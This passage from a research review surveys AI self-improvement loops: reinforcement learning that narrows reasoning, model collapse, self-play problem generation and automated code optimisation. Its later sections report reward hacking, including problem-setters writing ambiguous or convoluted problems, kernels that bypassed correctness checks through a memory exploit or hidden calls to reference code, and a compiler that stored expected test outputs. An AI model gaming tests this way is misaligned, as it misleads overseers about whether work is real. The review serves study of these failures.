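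Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's correct solutions to the hardest school-level problems and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The curves looked much the same in programming, where guessing is almost impossible. The trained models' lower entropy explains only part of the difference. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

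The model regressed even though the checker judged each solution accurately. Rewarding one solution can make others less likely, and the reward does not measure this loss. The loss may not matter to a user who wants one good answer, but it matters in an improvement loop, because once the model stops sampling a rare correct solution, later rounds cannot reinforce it.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already named a similar pattern "self-improvement reversal". According to Lin's *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), the 2024 study found that repeated rounds of fine-tuning and preference optimisation raised pass@1 but made outputs less varied, hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem and biased the models towards easy ones. These methods differ from REINFORCE and GRPO, so the narrowing is not specific to either.

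Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that current training of this kind adds no new reasoning ability and only makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports them. It identifies 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model had solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. These problems were easy, though, and the study also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

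Other researchers reject the general claim. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Up RL* that prolonged training can unlock more diverse reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems into a curriculum can move a model past the base model's limits.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, but they reply that base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This reply is reasonable for a single competition problem but weaker for long tasks. Suppose a project needs 20 steps in a row to go right. A base model that gets each step right 50% of the time would complete the project about once in a million attempts, while a trained model that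 gets each step right 90% of the time would complete it in 12% of attempts. Training would make the project practical even though the base model could already do each step. For forecasts of AI research, whether the gains in reliability continue may therefore matter more than whether training elicits abilities or creates them.

### When the trained score itself falls

Lin, a researcher at Meta, reports a more dramatic failure. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming, rewarding only programs that passed every test. In a single 200-step run with REINFORCE, the 7B model's pass@1, the score that training optimised, rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell to near zero by step 200. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same throughout. Lin attributes the collapse to the model narrowing onto brittle patterns, but did not measure diversity.

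The main experiment chained ten campaigns of 20 steps each, and every campaign started from a checkpoint of the one before. Lin compared three remedies, separately and in combination:

- Between-campaign memory compares each campaign's final score with its best one. It restarts from the best checkpoint, and after a severe drop it shortens the next campaign.
- Early stopping also restarts from the best checkpoint, and it ends each campaign three steps after the point where the previous one peaked, with a minimum of eight steps.
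- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the update rule. Lin's version uses the group comparison but not the ratio ρₜ.

The table gives the average pass@1 at the end of the tenth campaign. Brackets show Lin's 95% intervals, and n is the number of chains, each with a different random seed.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% [2.1, 9.5], n = 5 | 11.8% [5.2, 18.3], n = 5 |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5% [6.3, 12.7], n = 5 | 13.8% [2.8, 27.3], n = 5 |
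| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2%, n = 5 | 22.2% [14.1, 28.0], n = 3 |
| GRPO | 6.8%, n = 4 or 5 | 20.7% [15.7, 25.1], n = 5 |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7%, n = 4 | 20.4% [10.9, 28.6], n = 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% [0.0, 28.1], n = 3 |

At 7B, early stopping and GRPO both ended with nearly twice the score of plain REINFORCE, though the intervals overlap. The two methods seem to have worked differently. Under GRPO, the score still fell about 17 points from its peak to the end of each campaign, much as it did under REINFORCE, but final scores were higher and held up better from one campaign to the next.

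Lin therefore expected early stopping to add to GRPO's gains. It added about 3 points in two of three chains. The third chain reached 65% in its seventh campaign but had fallen to zero by the end of its tenth.

At 3B, memory helped most. Lin's interval for its advantage over plain REINFORCE, with chains paired by seed, runs from +0.4 to +8.9 points. But two of the five pairs supply nearly all of that advantage, and resampling methods like Lin's tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are so few chains. A standard t-interval on the same five differences runs from about −2.4 to +11.7, which includes zero. The 3B results don't clearly separate the methods, and because the model ends below 10% under all of them, they are weak evidence of how larger models would respond.

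A bigger doubt is that the measurements may be too noisy to show a real rise and fall. According to Lin's appendix, the score at each step is the share of 16 attempts that pass on one randomly chosen problem. Scores measured this way would rise and fall even if the model never changed. If every attempt at every problem had a 20% chance of passing, the best of 20 scores would exceed the last by about 20 points on average. The average peaks in the ten-campaign chains, 34% to 37%, are lower than this method would produce, so those scores probably average over more attempts. Noise may therefore explain only part of the 17-point drop. Noise could also explain why most of each drop came in a single step, which Lin interprets as a cliff.

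Two of Lin's own checks strengthen the doubt. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from three checkpoints of the 200-step run. The final reading was 81% when training restarted from the peak at step 50, and zero when it restarted from the "collapsed" checkpoint at step 150. But the readings averaged 27% and 24% over the 20 steps, both close to the untrained model's 25%.

After five REINFORCE campaigns, Lin also tested 7B models on two held-out sets of Python problems. They averaged 12.3% on the first and 41.5% on the second, while an untrained 32B model scored 37.7% and 34.2%. The two sets were about equally hard for the larger model, so it is hard to explain why the trained models look badly damaged on the first set but beat the larger model on the second.

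The untrained 7B model scored 25.0% on the set where the damage appears. If that figure is comparable with the ten-campaign results, no remedy did better on average than leaving the model untrained. Lin's recorded scores collapsed, but how far the models themselves regressed is uncertain, so the falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' work is the stronger evidence of regression.

Penalising movement away from the starting model did not solve the problem in either study. Most of Lin's campaigns with a penalty ended near zero. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

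### Larger and longer runs

Larger models seem to be less affected, but the evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared trained and base models on the AIME mathematics competition. At 7 billion parameters, the base model eventually caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' results. At 32 billion, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. But Yue and colleagues found that another trained 32-billion model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base on the same competition and eventually fell behind. The two models were trained differently, and pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, so size alone does not determine whether the base model catches up.

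The 2026 evidence points more to collapse being delayed than prevented. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that models with better initial mathematics scores generally collapsed later, although its rewards did not come from a checker. *What Broke & Why* concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not prevent every case. None of these studies used models as large as the leading commercial ones. Companies clearly get large gains from this kind of training but, as with other supervised loops, outsiders see few of the failures.

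Of the methods Yue and colleagues tested, only training on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a model's success rate well above its base model's at every number of attempts. Those solutions could include approaches that the model would almost never have sampled itself. A developer whose model is the strongest available has no stronger model to copy from, so it has to find new solutions through better exploration or by giving the model new problems.

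## Training on data and problems the model generates

A model can also write its own training material, either text for the next version to imitate or problems for itself to practise on. Training only by imitating generated text tends to lose information. Practising on self-written problems has improved models, but mostly in the first few rounds.

### Model collapse

Suppose a collection has 100 documents, each on a different topic. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, picking a topic at random each time. Some topics come up more than once, so on average only about 63 of the 100 appear. If the next model trains only on the new documents, it never learns about the other 37. If this process repeats, about 27 topics remain after five generations and 16 after ten. If a topic had instead started with ten of the 100 documents, it would still be there after ten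 generations about 80% of the time. Rare topics therefore vanish first, even when every model perfectly learns the proportions in its training data.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data.

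Developers normally add synthetic data to their existing data rather than replace it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared the two approaches. In linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly, replacing the data makes the test error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. The batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its random errors add variance in proportion to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6. Experiments with language models and image models showed the same pattern.

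The dispute has since narrowed. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in a regression setting even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier bound, since an error can stay bounded without shrinking as data are added. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term and concluded that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, the clearest example being that all the original data are discarded. Collapse like that in the jackrabbit example is therefore easy to avoid, but it is still unclear how much accumulated synthetic data slows later progress.

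Keeping old data may not help when the model influences what new data exist. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified model of an AI system retrained on its conversations with users. Even when the system and its users share the same objective, retraining can settle on a poor outcome because it explores too little, and in some cases the system ends up worse than it began.

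### R-Zero: problems labelled by vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models without human-written problems or answers. It uses two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round of training has three steps.

1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver, with its weights frozen, answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. A penalty for problems with similar wording reduces it. GRPO then updates the Challenger.
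2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 problems. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
3. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label, as in test-time reinforcement learning, and GRPO trains the Solver on these labels.

The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen model. The last row gives the accuracy of the labels for the 4-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues measured this accuracy by comparing 200 labels per round with GPT-4o's answers.

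| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B model | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B model | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Label accuracy, 4B | | 79% | 69% | 63% | not reported |

All three models finished well above where they started, and the largest was the last to peak. But 84% of the 4B model's best gain came in the first round.

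The labels got worse because the problems got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly and only 47% of the third round's. The design also works against accurate labels, because it rewards the Challenger most when the Solver's answers are evenly split, which is when a vote among them is least reliable. In *AERO* (2026), a similar loop, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35% by the fifth round. Repeated voting does not always make labels worse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy rose over three rounds with a model that labelled existing problems rather than inventing harder ones.

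Wrong labels alone don't clearly explain the drop in round 4. The 4B model kept improving while its label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that the effects of scattered wrong labels mostly cancel out.

R-Zero was also useful as preparation for fine-tuning on human-labelled problems. Fine-tuning alone gave the 4B model a score of 49.0, about the same as R-Zero's best. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the same fine-tuning gave 51.3, but three rounds gave only 49.6, although the score before fine-tuning was still rising. An 8B model went from 53.2 to 56.8 with three rounds, so the larger model again benefited for longer.

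### Absolute Zero: problems labelled by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a Python interpreter. One model sets and solves the problems, each involving a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

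When the model proposes a program and an input, the system runs them. It rejects the proposal if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the problem, which the model then attempts several times. The reward for proposing the problem is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts.

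A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. It beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although the models it was compared with had trained on thousands of human-curated problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though it practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the others continued to improve.

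Running the code keeps labels accurate as problems get harder, because a long program's output is as easy to check as a short one's. Zhao and colleagues did not report a decline like R-Zero's, but when Wang and colleagues later ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on a 4B model, all six improved, levelled off and then declined. Accurate labels did not prevent the decline in that experiment, though they may delay it.

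Learning to set better problems also contributed less than the design suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model to solve problems but only prompted it to write them, it still achieved 80% of the gain from training it to do both. In R-Zero, a Solver that practised on an untrained Challenger's problems achieved about two thirds of the full gain with an 8B model and one third with a 4B model.

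### Problem-setters that game their reward

Both systems reward difficulty (P) as a stand-in for how much the solver will learn from a problem (T), but the two can differ. In R-Zero, an ambiguous question whose answers split evenly between two readings receives the full reward of 1, while a well-posed problem on which eight in ten answers agree receives 0.4. The filter then keeps the ambiguous question and discards the well-posed one.

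Such problems become more common when training runs for long enough. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model, the solver, to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the problem-setter, wrote a related, easier one for practice. The problem-setter was rewarded for writing theorems that the solver could prove, but only rarely. After about four million attempts, it switched to long, convoluted statements. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals'. Such a statement is true if any one part is, which probably makes it easy to write something provable but confusing. The solver could prove many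 more of the practice theorems, but they didn't help it prove more of the originals.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The two scores are multiplied, so a difficult but pointless theorem earns little. With the Guide, the theorems' conclusions stayed close to normal length and the projected final solve rate rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. This gain is small given that the projections varied by up to 1.1 points depending on which data went into the fit. Basing each practice theorem on an unsolved one appears to have mattered more. Without either feature, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A frozen problem-setter did worse than the one that gamed its reward, because the solver soon mastered everything the frozen setter could write.

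The full system still counts as a success for long-running self-play. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem. But the smaller model also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. Human work contributed to this result, since Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and looked for flaws.

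A problem-setter can also keep writing the same problem in different words. A solver learns the same division from "A train covers 120 kilometres in two hours; how fast is it?" and "A baker makes 120 loaves in two hours; how many per hour?" R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, which *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes as encouraging only surface-level variety. A successor, R-Diverse, penalises problems that call for similar solutions, both within a batch and across rounds. It is one of two remedies for repetition compared in *Questioning the Questions* (2026). In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 4B model, R-Diverse averaged 52.6 in mathematics and R-Zero 48.9, so repetition probably accounts for a sizeable part of R-Zero's limit.

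### Which problems enter training

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gate, the rule that admits problems to training, matters more than the reward, which most proposed fixes change. In a loop like Absolute Zero's, a 4B Qwen model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When predicting, the model was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

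| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | on | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | off | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | off | below 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement without a gate led to the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues had found. Python accuracy also collapsed even when the solver had to match the true output. Without the gate, the problem-setter wrote programs whose output depends on chance, such as the order in which Python prints a set. These outputs are very difficult to predict, so the programs earn a high reward for difficulty, but the solver can learn nothing from them. No such program exists in the artificial language, and there the solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting level without a gate. Avoiding collapse seems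 to depend on each problem having a definite answer, whether a gate or the language itself ensures it.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected programs through. Accuracy on the Python task was still 65% when they admitted 20% of these programs, but below 1% when they admitted 40%. At 40%, the average over several kinds of coding test was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

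Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under any reward they tested. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because Shafayat and colleagues' models collapsed even though nearly all their training problems had definite answers. Those models' accuracy on the hardest training set peaked only after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, counting repeats. Pu and colleagues' runs ended after at most 5,600, so they may have been too short to show a similar collapse.

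Learning still stalled under the strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the model's proposals entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older problems. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Measuring what a round adds

A loop may therefore need a way to tell when its own data have run out. Wang and colleagues propose "learnable information gain". After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's problems and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's data compared with the data it trained on. In symbols,

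Cₜ = Lₜ₋₁(Dₜ) − Lₜ₋₁(Dₜ₋₁)

where Dₜ is the data from round t and Lₜ₋₁ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model from the round before. If that model fits its data perfectly, the gain is equal to

KL(Dₜ ‖ Dₜ₋₁) + H(Dₜ) − H(Dₜ₋₁)

where H is the entropy of each round's data. If the KL divergence is 0.2 but entropy falls by 0.2, the gain is zero. The measure thus gives no credit to a round that changes the data only by narrowing them.

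In the 15-round run described earlier, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Accuracy then fell from 43% to 38% by round 8 and 29% by round 15. The number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at each problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Across the six methods, the gain dropped below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold needed no labelled problems and raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight.

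The formula measures novelty, which is less than its name suggests. Random text would score highly because the small model couldn't predict it, and so would a new batch of unusual but wrong answers. The measure therefore works as a warning only when a loop fails by repeating itself. Pu and colleagues' ungated problem-setter, which produced new but unpredictable programs, might not trigger the warning.

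*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines closed loops, in which a model writes, answers and judges its own problems. Everything in the loop comes from the same weights, so the loop adds no information in the strict sense, but it can make existing information more usable. For example, a model can easily multiply two prime numbers and then set itself the much harder problem of recovering them from the product. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that such opportunities run out unless the model also grows or draws on outside sources.

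Experiments with new data support the second part. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that locates things in satellite images, improved from 62% to 70% over six rounds on a fixed set of queries, by which point it had nearly levelled off. When the researchers doubled the accumulated data at each stage, the system kept improving. Wang and colleagues gained another 2.1 points in mathematics by adding outside problems chosen to resemble the ones their model got wrong. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples to work from.

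### Self-play in Go and its blind spots

Self-play has gone much further in the board game Go. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked ahead from each position to find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game.

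The rules of Go make this loop much more reliable than R-Zero's. They determine the winner exactly, so the label on a game is as accurate for superhuman players as for beginners. The difficulty also keeps pace with the learner because its opponent improves too. The opponent can't win by making the game ambiguous, whereas a problem-setter can be rewarded for a badly worded question.

Yet a program can have serious weaknesses even when every game it trains on is correctly labelled. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that also learned through self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary. In its most effective strategy, it induced KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then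 surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

In self-play, P is the result against copies of the same program, and T is the ability to beat any opponent. The rules give the correct result for each game, but the way the program plays determines which games take place. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way as the original, so it rarely attacks them, and the positions that would expose the error rarely arise. More self-play of the same kind can make the program stronger in the games it already plays without correcting the mistake.

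*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring strategy. Language models that set their own problems could fail in the same way, because a problem-setter and solver that share weights are likely to share blind spots.

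## Optimising programs against automatic tests

An improvement loop can also work on a program instead of the model's weights. A language model edits the program, a test suite or timer scores the new version, and the model then edits the best versions again. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code this way, but the program is more often separate from the system editing it, such as a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre.

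Tests can miss faults, and scoring programs on speed adds another weakness, because a program can finish sooner by skipping some of the work. Optimising programs against automatic tests has saved Google a lot of computing power, but it has also produced large apparent speedups that were not real.

### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs that can be scored automatically. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that returns one or more scores. The system then works in rounds of four steps each.

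1. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other past programs and their scores.
2. A language model proposes edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
3. The system applies the edits and runs the scoring function. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database.

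*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The database keeps programs of different kinds as well as the top scorers, which guards against the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes. The loop also benefits from building on earlier programs. On two mathematical tasks, a version that always restarted from the original program did clearly worse with the same amount of computation.

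Google applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of its own computing systems. Two of them involve kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on an AI chip.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that ranks machines for each data-centre job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | Ranks only machines that can run the job; tested on unseen workloads |
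| The rule that splits up a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Leaves the mathematics alone; tested on unseen input sizes |
| The code for attention, a core operation in language models | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Compared with the original on random inputs; experts confirmed the final version |
| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers verified the circuit |

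The first two safeguards are the strongest, because AlphaEvolve could change how efficiently the system ran but not what it computed. A bad scheduling rule would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. Google also directly measured the target, which was the rule's savings across the whole fleet. According to Google DeepMind (2025), those savings matched the simulator's prediction, and by May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year. The circuit change mattered less, since later design tools found the same saving independently.

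The gains from improving any one component soon reach a limit. If making a kernel 23% faster shortens training by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version could not save more than that. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that they take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. Optimising the kernel did become much faster, taking days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

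AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems that involve finding an object with some measurable property. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In separate work, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate method to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a method could not score well by being only approximately correct.

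The loop can still be gamed if the evaluator is weaker. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to outside customers, and Google Cloud's developer guide, *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that the system may find inputs that produce artificially high scores. It recommends checking the winning programs on held-out data.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a similar system for writing kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips. Lange, Prasad and colleagues tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks (*The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). The system first translated each operation into a working kernel, using error messages to correct its attempts. It then generated faster variants in batches, discarded those whose output did not match PyTorch's, and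 showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as a guide for the next batch.

In the reported results, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. A few kernels were more than 50 times faster. The headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

Within days, a user who had examined some of the kernels found a flaw in the evaluation code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the system had found a memory exploit that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana acknowledged the problem and said that its system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised for the oversight, described a more robust evaluation and promised a revised paper.

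*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a closely related exploit. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the checker reads reused memory that still holds a correct answer. Such a kernel is very fast, so a loop that selects for speed will choose it over any real improvement. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a flaw like this by accident, a search through 2,000 edits has about an 86% chance of finding it.

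The largest speedups therefore deserved the most suspicion. Arithmetic rules out some of them. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second needs at least a third of a millisecond to read a gigabyte of input, so a kernel that seems to finish sooner cannot have read it all. Some of the smaller speedups may have been real, but it is impossible to tell how many from the flawed evaluator's scores.

### How often proxy gains are real

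Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to measure how common such false gains are. Their study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, was for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR and is reprinted in full with their later benchmark, *SpecBench* (2026).

The workshop study used three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each edited programs for 100 steps, and a search procedure chose which versions to develop further. On 43 kernel tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation (P). The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained (T). On ten algorithm tasks, such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set.

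A run counted as reward hacking if its visible score improved but its hidden score did not, or if the hidden evaluation failed. By that definition, 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of algorithm runs were reward hacking.

The kernel figure is best read as the share of apparent speedups that were no use in training, whatever the reason, and not as evidence that models cheated three quarters of the time. Some edits sacrificed something that the real task needed, for example by working only for a narrow range of input sizes. But a kernel without such flaws could also fail the hidden test. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, a difference that is easy to lose in measurement noise.

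On kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one widened as the loop continued, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The agents probably found most of the real gains early but still had many ways to raise the visible score. A developer who stopped at step 10 would have missed some real gains but accepted far fewer false ones.

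The study compared five configurations to test whether the models could detect their own reward hacking. One configuration ran the plain loop. In the other four, the model sometimes reviewed its past edits and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and later prompts included any resulting warning. The table gives reward hacking rates averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
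|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score, the most natural rule, cut the rate by 19 points on kernels but raised it by 21 on algorithms. Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so that result may not replicate. The differences in the last column are also uncertain because there were only ten algorithm tasks. The selection rule stayed the same throughout, so the loop still rewarded false gains even when the model identified them.

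The models ranked differently by how often they failed than by how large their failures were. Without reviews, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest failure rate on kernels, at 84.0%, but the smallest average gap between visible and real improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest failure rate, 70.5%, and the largest gap.

### Programs that pass tests but do not work

*SpecBench* extends the comparison to 30 larger programs, from a text parser to an operating system. The agent sees tests of individual features, and the hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower, especially for weaker models and larger programs. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about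 a fifth of the variation.

Selection can discard real progress, as it did in one run where an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. At one point the agent had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop selected a later version that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and compiled nothing. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

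Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often the agent built features that worked separately but not together, which is closer to unfinished work than to cheating. A gap also appeared in a different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. That compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting invalid programs. The large test suite that guided the compiler's development contained only valid ones.

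Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by adding tests that combine features, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, although they do little for one that cannot satisfy all the requirements at once.

There is also evidence that the problem can shrink. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the workshop study's method to a series of agents produced by repeatedly rewriting their harness. Reward hacking on kernel tasks declined over the series, although those tasks were not used to select the agents. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites were responsible.

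### When training rewards the exploit

In the loops above, an exploit affects one program. If reinforcement learning rewards it, the model learns to use it on later tasks too. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write kernels, explains why a model can quickly come to rely on exploits when the task is too hard. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a kernel. Fifteen genuine attempts fail, and one passes through a hidden call to the original PyTorch code. GRPO's formula gives the fake an advantage of +3.87 and each genuine failure −0.26, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem except how to fake a kernel.

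*Kevin*'s developers switched from a model with 7 billion parameters to a more capable one with 32 billion, so that genuine attempts would succeed more often. The stronger model still took shortcuts, optimising the simple operations in a task and leaving the one worth optimising untouched. The developers then gave no reward to any answer that relied on PyTorch's own operations. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six types of exploit during the training of a much stronger model, including generated code that called the original code, added computation that changed nothing, or contained an optimised version that never ran.

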